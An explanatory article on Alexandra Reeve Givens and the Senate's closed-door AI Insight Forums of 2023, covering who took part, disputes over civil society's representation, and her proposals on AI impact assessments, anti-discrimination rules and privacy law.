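# Alexandra Reeve Givens at the Senate AI Insight Forums of 2023

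## The Senate forums and the one Givens attended

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed meetings on artificial intelligence that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the United States Senate, held with three other senators between September and December 2023. Schumer, a New York Democrat, intended them as preparation for federal AI legislation. The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, later reported in a policy roadmap that more than 150 experts had taken part across the nine meetings.

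One of those experts was Alexandra Reeve Givens, a lawyer who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights nonprofit in Washington. She was previously chief counsel for intellectual property and antitrust on the Senate Judiciary Committee, and then ran a new institute for technology law and policy at Georgetown University.

Givens (2023), in *Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens*, described CDT as a nonpartisan, 28-year-old organisation whose mission is to defend the rights and liberties of people who use digital technology. It works on issues including how companies handle personal data, government surveillance, and the software that schools and public agencies rely on. In October 2023 it was also expanding its work on AI. Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) told subscribers in *AI Regulation Heats Up* that it had just opened an AI Governance Lab to deal directly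 with AI companies, support public-interest advocates and advise policymakers on standards.

CDT is part of what people in Washington call civil society, meaning organisations outside government and business, such as civil-rights, consumer and digital-rights groups. People differ on whether the term includes trade unions. The four hosts put unions and think tanks under the heading of academia and civil society, but the participant counts below keep unions separate.

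Two more terms recur in the debate: "developer," meaning whoever builds an AI system, and "deployer," meaning whoever uses it on people. In her statement, Givens gives the example of a small business owner deciding whether to use an automated hiring tool. The owner would be the deployer, and the firm that made the tool is the developer.

### Why Schumer chose forums over hearings

Congress normally gathers expert opinion in public committee hearings, where witnesses read opening statements and then each member asks questions for five minutes, often on unrelated points. Schumer explained why he wanted something else for AI in a speech on 21 June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS, 2023). He thought hearings were too slow, because AI would have changed by the time Congress acted. He also thought Congress had too little to build on. It had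 legislated on labour and health care for generations, but even experts were unsure which questions lawmakers should ask about AI.

So Schumer proposed to seat people who disagreed at one table and let them argue while the senators listened. He named developers, executives, scientists, community leaders, workers and national-security specialists, and said the panels would include sceptics. The committees would still write the bills. He told Axios, in *CEOs tell senators*, that his model was the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which funds semiconductor production and research. He wanted a similar bipartisan effort, in which committees would draw on what the experts had told the forums. In their roadmap, the hosts also justified the forums on the grounds that AI does not fit within any single committee's jurisdiction.

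None of this required closed meetings, but Schumer told reporters on the day of the first one that he wanted an "unvarnished" conversation there, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims ‘some consensus’ on AI legislation after forum* (2023). He also said that some later forums would be shared with the public. Senators from both parties immediately attacked the decision to close the meetings. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, a running record at Tech Policy Press, still called the series private when it ended in December.

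Schumer hosted the forums with Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, a fellow Democrat who co-chaired the Senate's AI caucus, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. They did not all want the same thing. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, that Young said he was taking part largely to make sure that Congress acted, but no more broadly than it had to. Rounds spoke of medical technology and of getting more data to doctors, a subject he called personal after his wife's death from cancer.

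At the first forum, each participant had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice. Senator John Hickenlooper told the Washington Examiner that there were several such rounds and that the participants argued with one another. All 100 senators were invited, but those who came could not question the guests. Later sessions had more structure. The sixth, on privacy and liability, had two one-hour parts. Majority Leader Schumer announced in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023) that he and Young would lead the first part and Heinrich and Rounds the second.

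Outsiders therefore have to piece the discussions together from official statements, remarks to the press and leaks, as Miller noted of the first forum. Schumer's office published many of the participants' written statements, including the one from Givens. These are good evidence of what participants wanted from Congress, but much weaker evidence of what they discussed at the forums.

### The first forum, 13 September

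Schumer told Axios that he had called all 22 invited guests and urged them to come (*Schumer previews the next AI forum*, 2023). VentureBeat published the guest list beforehand.

Twelve of the 22 led technology companies, had founded them or used to run them:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, from companies whose main business is AI models;
- Elon Musk of Tesla and X, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Arvind Krishna of IBM, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia and Alex Karp of the data-analysis firm Palantir;
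- Bill Gates, formerly of Microsoft, and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google.

Two guests headed trade associations, Charles Rivkin for the film studios and Eric Fanning for the aerospace industry. Three were union presidents: Elizabeth Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation; Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers; and Meredith Stiehm of the Writers Guild. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Janet Murguía of the Latino organisation UnidosUS came from civil-rights groups. The remaining three were researchers and advocates: Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology.

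The hosts' roadmap gives a longer list of 31 names for that day. The extra nine were colleagues of the original guests, such as Brad Smith of Microsoft and Nick Clegg of Meta.

Givens is on neither list. She spoke at the second forum, on innovation, on 24 October 2023. Her written statement bears that date and subject, and CDT's newsletter of Friday 27 October mentions her speaking there that Tuesday. Two people who did attend in September, Raji and Chowdhury, were on the advisory committee of CDT's new AI lab when CDT announced it in October.

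Turnout among senators was unusually high. Schumer counted more than 60, and Miller put the number above 65, about two-thirds of the chamber. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had said he would not attend.

The best-known moment of the day was a show of hands on whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight Forum* that he had asked everyone in the room, and that every person raised a hand. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, gave reporters the same account, according to Michigan Public (2023).

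There is little reason to doubt the vote, but it was easy to say yes because the question didn't specify a rule, regulator or penalty. The guests disagreed on those matters. Some wanted a new federal agency for AI, Miller reported, while others preferred to work through existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards. Krishna opposed requiring companies to obtain a licence, an approach Microsoft had endorsed. The guests also disagreed about "open source" models, whose makers release them for anyone to use and modify. One attendee told the Associated Press anonymously that there seemed to be broad support for some form of independent assessment of AI systems. That is a more specific point of agreement than the show of hands, but it rests on one person's impression.

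### The second forum, 24 October

Schumer's broad use of the word "innovation" explains why a digital-rights advocate was invited to a meeting on the subject. *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum* distinguishes "transformative" innovation, meaning systems that might find cures or strengthen national security, from "sustainable" innovation, meaning the tools and laws that make AI more accountable, transparent and secure. Both were on the agenda in October. Alondra Nelson, one of the participants, was not persuaded by the division and told Miller that all innovation needed to be transformational, because the status quo was not sustainable.

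The 21 participants were less famous than the September group, and most did not run technology companies. Three were investors: Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz, John Doerr of Kleiner Perkins and Steve Case of Revolution. Five were executives at Stripe (payments), Micron (chips), Cohere (AI), AbSci (biotechnology) and Altana (supply chains). A sixth executive, Austin Carson, led SeedAI, which Miller also described as an AI company.

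Six came from universities and research institutes. Two of them, Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, had worked in the White House on its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 set of principles that Givens drew on in her statement. The others were the economist Tyler Cowen, the computer scientist Jodi Forlizzi, the engineer Kofi Nyarko and Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

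There was one union representative, Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO Technology Institute. The other five led nonprofits with very different concerns:

- Givens, for CDT;
- Derrick Johnson, for the civil-rights organisation NAACP;
- Max Tegmark, for the Future of Life Institute, which had called in March for a pause in training the most powerful models;
- Stella Biderman, for EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models;
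- Ylli Bajraktari, for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which is concerned with American competitiveness.

Far fewer senators came. Participants told VentureBeat that about 20 senators and 60 Senate staff attended at least part of the forum (*Insiders say latest closed door Senate AI meeting was encouraging*). The senators' absence may have mattered less than it seems to someone who wanted to influence the text of a bill, because staff do much of the drafting in Congress.

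Much of the discussion was about funding. Schumer again asked for a show of hands, this time on whether AI innovation would need significant federal funding, and every hand went up, Venkatasubramanian told *Time*. Rounds afterwards gave the amounts as $8 billion in the next year, $16 billion the year after and $32 billion in the third, figures that originated with the National Security Commission on AI in 2021. The hosts wrote in their roadmap that all attendees supported at least those levels. Schumer was slightly more careful in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Success Of The Second Bipartisan AI Insight Forum*, where he attributed the view to "just about everybody in the room".

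Bajraktari told FedScoop that the other main topics were the supply of skilled workers, including through immigration, and the safeguards government should place on AI (*Sen. Chuck Schumer’s second AI Insight Forum covers increased R&D funding*, 2023).

Participants agreed less on regulation. The week before, Andreessen had published a manifesto that seemed to Miller to equate regulating AI with murder. One person in the room told Axios that there was some scepticism about licensing (*Second Capitol AI forum emphasizes need for funding*, 2023). Rounds said that participants differed over privacy and over large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

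Givens spoke to Tech Policy Press shortly after the meeting. She said the tension over the right path on regulation was "very visible in the room" but did not feel "completely insurmountable". She noticed that the industry participants concentrated on research funding, and this seemed to appeal to Schumer, who was thinking of the forums as AI's version of the CHIPS and Science Act. She thought that Congress was clearly paying attention and that the exercise was worth doing, but added that "the important part will come when they start putting pen to paper".

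Her impression of the mood fits other accounts. Venkatasubramanian told Time he was pleasantly surprised at how forcefully many business participants argued for regulation, and he told Miller that what remained was "a question of degree". He and Givens both favoured new rules, so they may have been listening for signs of agreement. But Evan Smith of Altana, who came from the business side, also found the senators constructive.

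Tegmark's account was less positive. He tried to raise the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but said that another participant told the group not to discuss such things. The discussion may have been as calm as Givens described partly because the group avoided such topics.

The hosts' summary of the day emphasizes funding. Besides the spending targets, they recorded suggestions about digital infrastructure, skilled immigration, involving workers in design, and avoiding "regulatory roadblocks" that could harm competition. They did not mention the mandatory assessments of AI systems or the civil-rights protections that Givens had asked for in writing.

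CDT took part again on 8 November, when Samir Jain, its vice-president of policy, joined the forum on privacy and liability. The last two forums met on 6 December, and Rounds then told the press it was time for the committees "to actually step in". The committees were now responsible for the drafting, which Givens had called the important part.

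## The dispute over closed doors and civil society's place

People were arguing about who would shape federal AI law well before the committees took over the drafting. Some objected that the forums were held in private, others that the wrong people were invited. Many critics made both complaints, but they are separate problems, since a public meeting can still have a lopsided guest list.

### The case for closing the doors

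Schumer's defence of privacy assumes that people behave differently in front of cameras. An executive who testifies in public is also addressing shareholders, regulators and competitors, and a senator with five minutes may use them to address voters at home. One participant told Fortune (2023) that the senators who came to the forums were trying to learn, and that nobody was after a partisan "zinger TV moment".

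Some senators said they had learned something. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, told the press that she had expected the first forum to be "a nothingburger" but had found it extremely helpful. Cantwell told Axios that the forum was speeding up her committee's work because its members were getting so much input from key players.

The organisers could also point out that the forums had no power to make law. Schumer said that committees "must continue to be the key drivers" of Congress's response, according to the law firm Mintz (2023). After the hosts issued their roadmap in May 2024, he met with the committee chairs and urged them to send AI bills to the full Senate, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*. On this view, the forums were meant to inform senators, and the public would have its say once there was a bill to discuss.

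It is hard to judge from outside how much the privacy encouraged frankness. Raji doubted in advance that the executives would be very frank. On 31 August 2023 she wrote on X that many of them would act as "talking heads for their policy/comms teams", a post that appears in The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*. Confino (2023), in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, found that the technology leaders' recommendations to reporters afterwards largely matched their companies' interests. Zuckerberg, for example, praised open-source AI two months after Meta had released a model free of charge. But those were public remarks, and the executives may have been franker inside.

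### Warren and Hawley

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Hawley raised the best-known objections in the Senate. Warren attended the first forum and complained that senators had to listen without asking questions. Miller reported that she also asked why the press was shut out and called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent".

Her point about questions is harder for Schumer to answer. Privacy may make people more candid, but he could have closed the meeting and still let senators challenge what the executives told them. Without questions from senators, only the other guests could challenge the executives, so the choice of guests mattered even more.

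Hawley stayed away from the forum, which he called "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age". He wanted the executives to testify at open hearings, and told Communications Daily (2023) that Congress should write legislation that was not "dictated by tech moguls".

Hawley also disagreed with Schumer about how much Congress still had to learn. The day before the first forum, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed licensing AI companies and creating a federal agency to oversee them. If they were right that Congress knew enough to start legislating, three months of private meetings delayed that work.

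Open hearings would not have solved the problem of the guest list, though. Blumenthal and Hawley led a Judiciary subcommittee that held public hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) found that the participants in those hearings overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. But the hearings left a public record, so Leach could analyse how witnesses talked about AI, which nobody outside the room can do for the forums.

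### Wiley, Murguía and Raji

Critics from civil society cared most about the guest lists, especially the first forum's. That meeting had the most senators and the most press coverage, so its speakers had the best chance of defining the problem for everyone else. Raji had complained in her August post of a "severe underrepresentation" of civil society, academia and advocacy groups, and suspected that many people in government wrongly assumed such groups knew less about the technology. Venkatasubramanian told The Daily Beast, "We don't let the fox design the henhouse." He later took part in the second forum.

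Maya Wiley was more hopeful. Before the forum, she said its value lay in bringing technology companies together with people "on the receiving end" of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*. The next morning, on CNN (2023), she praised the four hosts but also described a "real power differential" between companies focused on competition and participants focused on people.

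As an example, Wiley said Musk had told the group to worry about the end of civilisation and not about self-driving cars. Raji objected that AI, including self-driving cars, was already hurting people. Wiley also noticed that many supporters of regulation did not want the European Union's version, which she admired for protecting consumers and privacy.

Both sides can cite this exchange. Raji contradicted one of the world's richest men to his face while senators listened, which is what Schumer had said the forums were for. But the public knows about it only because Wiley chose to describe it on television. Wiley wanted more such conversations "with the public", although she did not condemn the closed format when the presenter invited her to.

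Janet Murguía made the fullest argument for involving the people AI affects. In *Written Statement of Janet Murguía* (2023), she asked Congress to require their involvement from the start of a system's design through its development and the measurement of its results. She wrote that federal guidelines already recommended consulting them, but that this was not happening.

Her reasons concerned knowledge as well as fairness. As many as 35% of Latino households lacked consistent internet access at home, she wrote, and developers build AI systems from data gathered online. The systems may therefore contain too little information about Latinos, or wrong assumptions about them. A developer looking only at the data could easily miss what they leave out. She added that applicants for loans and jobs often never learn that an AI system screened them out, which makes it hard for them to complain.

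Murguía's demand was mainly about how companies build AI, but she applied the same principle to Congress and insisted that civil-rights groups take part wherever these decisions are made. She called the session "an important first step".

### The October letter and Access Now's complaint

On 17 October, a week before Givens spoke at the second forum, CDT and other public-interest groups sent an open letter to Congress. Human Rights Watch, which signed the letter, reported 87 signatories in *US: Congress must regulate artificial intelligence to protect rights* (2023).

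The groups wrote that the risks of AI "are not theoretical", and listed harms that people were already suffering:

- hiring software that puts up barriers for women, older people, people of colour and people with disabilities;
- inaccurate or badly designed systems that keep people from public benefits they need;
- faked audio and video, which criminals use for fraud and extortion and which could mislead voters;
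- wrongful arrests after police facial recognition picked out the wrong person, in most known cases a Black American;
- the loss of creative work to generative AI, the use of personal information to build models, and the energy and water that large models consume.

Their requests were modest by comparison. They asked legislators to consider how AI already affected people, to work closely with civil society on legislation, and to draw on the expertise of the communities most affected. They thanked the Senate for including "some key civil society representatives" in the first forum. They did not ask it to open the forums or set a quota of seats, and they proposed no particular rule. A letter signed by 87 organisations is likely to be general, and this one left the details to individual groups.

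A week later, on the day of the second forum, Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation that had also signed, complained more bluntly that the forum included investors, company leaders, academics and labour representatives, but "just a few civil society organizations" (Access Now, 2023). It named the NAACP, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute and CDT. Willmary Escoto, its US policy counsel, asked for more space for human-rights organisations at future forums.

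Access Now counted three of the 21 participants, or one in seven, as civil society. Its count included a union body but left out three nonprofits: the Future of Life Institute, EleutherAI and the Special Competitive Studies Project. Including them would double the total to six. At least two of them could reasonably be left out if the aim is to count people who speak for those harmed by AI. EleutherAI itself works on AI models, and the Special Competitive Studies Project was founded and chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google.

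Artists had a similar complaint. The film-maker and actor Justine Bateman pointed out that only one of the 43 guests at the first two forums, Stiehm of the Writers Guild, represented artists.

### Counting the seats

Miller's tracker has the best figures for the series as a whole. After six forums, she had counted 108 participants, including 44 from industry (about 41%), nearly 40 from civil society (a little over a third) and 14 from academia. The split between industry and civil society looks fairly even.

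But Miller defined civil society broadly, including unions and think tanks as well as advocacy groups. She reported that thirteen participants in the first seven forums came from unions, three of them at the seventh, so about ten of the "nearly 40" were from unions. That leaves fewer than 30 people from think tanks and advocacy groups combined, roughly a quarter of the total.

The think tanks, which included the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, did not all share CDT's goals, either. At the forum on elections, Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wanted developers to test AI tools before and after release. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute replied, in effect, that existing laws already covered many of the dangers. Counting their two seats together is a poor way to measure how well the forum represented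 people who fear discrimination.

The balance also varied widely between forums. Five of the 15 participants in the workforce forum came from unions. Among the 21 participants in the national security forum on 6 December, Miller found only two civil-society groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice, plus one union. She thought this forum was perhaps the least balanced of the nine.

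Julia Stoyanovich of New York University, who attended the fourth forum, was glad that the later meetings included more diverse voices. She remained unhappy about the first, because it was "perhaps the most visible".

Senators' attendance supports her view. More than 60 came to the first forum, where technology executives were most numerous. For the two forums on 8 November, where civil-rights and privacy advocates had many more of the seats, Miller listed eleven senators, besides the hosts, who attended at least part of one. Two senators came to the eighth forum. Civil society gained seats as fewer senators came, although Senate staff still attended.

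### Seats and influence

An invitation also did not guarantee much time to speak. The fourth forum gave sixteen participants two hours. Dominique Harrison, a specialist in racial equity, told Miller that she did not have enough time to raise her hand again about discrimination in banking. Several people said that Hoan Ton-That, the head of the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, spoke for a notable amount of time, partly because the format let people speak more freely than at a hearing. A labour leader pointed out in reply that facial recognition had also been used to monitor workers and identify protesters. At the national security forum, Schumer put his first few questions to Schmidt.

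The hosts' summary of the second forum left out the mandatory assessments and civil-rights protections that Givens had requested. That omission is better evidence of limited influence than seat counts or speaking time. It does not prove that industry got its way by dominating the conversation, because at least one host, Young, had wanted from the start for Congress to do no more than necessary.

In May 2024, days after the hosts issued their roadmap, Friends of the Earth and twelve other groups published *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), a reply that they called a shadow report. They argued that the forums had used up valuable time while regulators elsewhere acted, and that industry had steered the process towards public money for research and away from enforceable rules. They said that a "seat at the table" was no longer enough for civil society. They wanted lawmakers to start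 from the evidence that researchers and affected communities had already gathered, and supplied 206 sources under eleven headings, including racial justice, labour and climate change.

EPIC (2024), a privacy organisation that helped write the report, counted 53 organisations and individual advocates backing it. Access Now also endorsed it. Color of Change, whose president, Rashad Robinson, had taken part in the sixth forum, was a contributor.

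The report's evidence on influence mostly concerns activity outside the forums. Its contributors wrote that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $64 million on federal lobbying in 2023, and that Schumer had received more than $780,000 in campaign contributions from the technology sector. These figures help explain why a few extra seats might not change much, since companies have other ways to reach senators. They don't show that the money changed any particular passage of the roadmap.

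The contributors also overstated how much the forums had ignored their concerns. They listed the environment among the subjects "entirely left out of the conversation", but Miller recorded environmental risks as a topic at the fourth forum. They put industry's share of participants at 41%, which is less than half and matches Miller's count after six meetings.

CDT neither contributed to the shadow report nor signed it. The digital-rights group Public Knowledge, whose president had sat beside CDT's Samir Jain at the sixth forum, supported many of the report's goals but called the roadmap "an important step forward" on bipartisan consensus. The shadow report's contributors thought it was futile even to engage with the roadmap.

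By 2026 many of these groups were trying to stop a federal bill proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Demand Progress, which had signed the shadow report, organised a letter against it from more than 130 groups. The signatories warned that the bill would prevent states from regulating AI, according to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*.

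## What Givens asked Congress to put into law

In her written statement for the second forum, Givens first tried to persuade the senators that regulation would help the AI industry. She wrote that people too often dismissed worries about AI as "anti-innovation", and that Congress should reject the idea that dealing with AI's harms holds innovation back.

Her argument starts with someone deciding whether to use an AI system. The small business owner in her example has no good way to find out whether a hiring tool discriminates against some candidates. If it does, the owner could face a lawsuit and a damaged reputation, and will miss good employees. Someone choosing a generative AI tool has a similar problem, because the only information about its accuracy, bias and security comes from the company selling it. Givens had made the same point to The Atlantic that summer, calling the gap in knowledge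 an "extraordinary information asymmetry" in a remark reprinted in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *The Summer of AI* (2023).

Customers who cannot tell a good AI system from a bad one have little reason to trust either. Givens concluded that Congress should set minimum standards, and that rules making AI safe and fair would encourage people to adopt it. That effect is plausible for a business owner, who may have to answer for an AI tool's mistakes. It is less convincing for someone trying out a free chatbot, who can stop using it. Givens gave no figures on how many customers had avoided AI because they distrusted it.

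She took the content of the standards from two existing documents. One was the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The other was the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Givens found that they had converged on five elements of trustworthy AI:

- Systems are safe and effective, which for NIST includes being valid, reliable, secure and resilient.
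- They do not discriminate or have harmful bias.
- They protect privacy and keep data secure.
- People get notice and an explanation, and the system is transparent and accountable.
- Where appropriate, people can turn to a human alternative.

Givens wanted Congress to write the five elements into law. They closely follow the Blueprint's five principles. NIST's framework covers most of the same ground, but its characteristics of trustworthy AI do not include a human alternative, so Givens slightly overstated the agreement. Neither document bound any company, and both came from the executive branch, which can revise them. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

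### The Senate roadmap

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which hosted the forums, responded to the experts' many proposals by publishing a roadmap on 15 May 2024. The roadmap is advice to Senate committees and has no legal force. Its wording is much firmer on spending than on rules. The group wanted Congress to reach the research spending discussed at the second forum "as soon as possible", but asked committees to look for gaps in existing law and fill them "as needed".

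*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) includes Givens's reaction to the report. She said the four senators who hosted the forums had rightly acknowledged the main risks, but that after a year of work Congress needed to act on them. She called the work in the committees "slow and diffuse" and said the real test was whether the senators would now help to deliver the "guardrails" parts of their report.

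Her argument about innovation was more successful than her requests. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted far tougher action, but he credited the hosts with recognising that protecting privacy, ensuring safety and removing racial bias all support innovation.

Givens's position seems to have changed little since then. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *September Newsletter* (2025), she and Karen Kornbluh, a visiting fellow at CDT, wrote that month that "policymakers and companies" must make sure AI meets certain standards when it is put to use. They addressed companies more prominently than Givens had in her statement for senators, but made the same demand for standards.

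### Impact assessments

Givens first asked for a law requiring companies to carry out impact assessments of their AI systems. An impact assessment is a documented check of how a system works, whom it may harm and what the company has done about those risks. Givens wanted both developers and deployers to repeat these assessments for as long as a system is in use. A hiring tool that works well for office jobs might do badly when a warehouse uses it, and the developer would not find that problem with a single check.

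She also wanted the findings shared. The business owner should learn enough about the tool's risks and limitations to decide whether to buy it, and the applicants it screens should learn about them too. Regulators and the public would also get information.

Givens warned Congress not to let companies "simply self-certify" that they met vague standards. A company that self-certifies declares its own compliance, and nobody outside checks. She objected to the vague standards as well as the lack of an outside check, since even an independent auditor can't do much with a requirement that a tool be "reasonably fair". She did not say who should do the checking. She wrote of "auditing/impact assessments" as if they were one thing, although an audit measures a system against a stated standard and an outsider may conduct it.

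Congress was soon considering bills on both sides of this question. Three weeks after the forum, John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced a bill under which companies would have certified that their own highest-risk systems met federal standards. The Commerce Department would have set the standards, so they could have been specific, but the bill relied on the kind of declaration that worried Givens.

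The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Oregon Democrat Ron Wyden had reintroduced in September 2023, was closer to what she wanted. It would have required large companies to assess the systems they use for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, and to send summaries to the Federal Trade Commission. Neither bill passed. Wyden introduced his again in 2025, but Congress had not enacted a general duty to assess AI systems by December 2026.

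The AI Working Group did not ask for such a duty either. It encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and to hold back any that could not meet industry standards. It also asked committees to support "commercial AI auditing standards" and to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release.

### Civil rights and the hiring tool

Second, Givens asked Congress for basic protection of civil rights, privacy and data security. On civil rights, Givens asked for a ban on discrimination by AI systems and for the testing, transparency and explanations that people need to enforce the ban.

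Discrimination is already illegal in many settings. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 workers from discriminating by race, sex, religion or national origin. But it was written with employers in mind, and a firm that developed a hiring tool may argue that it isn't an employer. In *Statement of Samir Jain*, CDT's submission to the privacy forum, Jain (2023) warned that such ambiguity helps those responsible for AI harms claim that existing laws do not cover them. A ban aimed at AI systems could close this gap.

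#### A worked example

The business owner would need to know how the tool's pass rates compare between groups. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and the tool passes 60 from the first group and 40 from the second. The lower pass rate divided by the higher is 40/60, or about 0.67.

Federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for such cases in 1978, as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If one group's rate is below four-fifths (0.80) of the highest group's, the agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have had to pass 48 people from the second group to reach four-fifths.

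A low ratio does not prove discrimination, and in small samples it may mean very little. If each group had ten applicants, and six passed in one group and four in the other, the ratio would be the same 0.67. Even if everyone had the same 50% chance of passing, a gap in pass rates at least that large would occur about half the time. With 100 applicants in each group, it would occur less than 1% of the time. A small business may never have enough applicants to tell whether a gap is due to chance. The developer may have results from many customers, so it is in a much better position to find the problem. This is a practical reason to make developers test their tools and share the results.

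#### Disparate impact

The owner in this example never intended to treat anyone unfairly, and the tool may not use information about race or sex. The case would depend on disparate impact, the legal idea that a neutral rule can discriminate through its unequal effects. Jain gave the real example of Xerox, which found that employees who lived far from the office were more likely to quit. Those employees tended to come from lower-income neighbourhoods, so the company decided not to screen applicants by commuting time because doing so would have systematically discriminated against them.

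The Supreme Court established the idea in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act of 1991, according to SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. A lawsuit over the hiring tool would proceed in stages:

1. A rejected applicant shows that the tool, and not some other part of the hiring process, caused the difference between the groups.
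2. The owner then has to prove that the tool is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for example with evidence that people who score well on it do the job better.
3. If the owner succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the owner refused to adopt an equally useful method with less unequal effects.

Murguía and Jain both pointed out that the first stage is hard for an applicant who knows nothing about the tool. So the ban Givens wanted would do little without the testing and explanations she also asked for.

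Givens did not say whether her proposed ban should cover unintended effects. Her emphasis on testing suggests she thought it should, since testing can show a gap between groups but usually shows little about intent.

#### Federal enforcement in 2026

Disparate impact was still part of Title VII in 2026, but the federal government had largely stopped enforcing it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against job discrimination, decided to end investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, denounced the plan, citing the "inherent biases" that AI hiring tools can have.

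The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had also asked the Justice Department whether the disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. On 9 June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, answered that they were not, objecting to the EEOC's reading of the statute, including the Uniform Guidelines. The department said the guidelines had pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination, because employers could be liable for unequal results regardless of their likely intent.

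Under the department's reading, the business owner would have a much easier defence, needing only to show that the tool was reasonable, useful or served a valid business purpose. The applicant would have to prove that the tool directly caused the gap and identify a fairer method that worked equally well. National Law Review reported that this method would also have to match the original on cost and ease of administration.

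Courts do not have to accept this reading. The opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) told the firm's clients. The firm expected defendants to start using the department's arguments in court.

The four-fifths guideline is at more immediate risk of repeal than the statute. In July 2026 the EEOC listed the Uniform Guidelines for repeal, with final action projected for November and an effective date in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency later sent its plan to the White House for review.

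Repeal would leave the applicant's right to sue intact. It would also take away the owner's officially approved way to show that a tool is job-related. That is an odd result for Givens's argument, because a business would have less guidance about which tools it could safely use. The EEOC separately proposed to stop requiring employers to keep records for comparing selection results by race, sex and ethnicity, and nobody could calculate the 0.67 without those records.

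#### What Congress did about AI discrimination

Civil-rights groups were especially disappointed with this part of the Senate roadmap. The AI Working Group wrote that existing civil-rights laws needed to apply "consistently and effectively" to AI, and that regulators should be able to get the information they need to enforce them. But on disparate impact it acknowledged only that "some have concerns", and encouraged committees to explore how AI affects different groups, "both positively and negatively".

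Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, noted that the word "bias" appears three times in the document, twice in the appendix. Miller and Hendrix also quoted Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee, who said the hosts had raised his community's issues without recommending anything substantive. His organisation had already drafted a model law with a ban on algorithmic discrimination, bias testing before and after deployment, and a right to an explanation. These provisions are very close to what Givens had described.

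Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill along these lines, the AI Civil Rights Act, in September 2024. It would cover unintended discrimination and require independent audits, and is more specific than Givens's statement on both points. Markey reintroduced it in December 2025, but it had not become law a year later.

### Privacy and data security

Givens called a comprehensive privacy law "long overdue" and thought Congress could immediately address some of AI's harms by passing one. If it could not pass one, she thought any AI law should include basic privacy protections, with particular care for sensitive data.

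The central rule would be data minimization, which Jain defined as collecting and processing only the data a company needs to provide its product or service. For instance, a hiring tool might need an applicant's work history but not their phone's location history. Jain expected such a rule to reduce the amount of personal data in AI training data.

He also wanted to move away from the current notice-and-consent system, which he said relied on the "fiction" that people read privacy policies and make informed choices. Relying on consent can also affect how well AI works. If members of some groups are less likely to agree to the use of their data, a system trained only on data from people who agreed may work badly for everyone else. Jain would therefore make developers responsible for reducing the risks, for example by leaving out biometric data and checking whether a model has memorised personal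 details.

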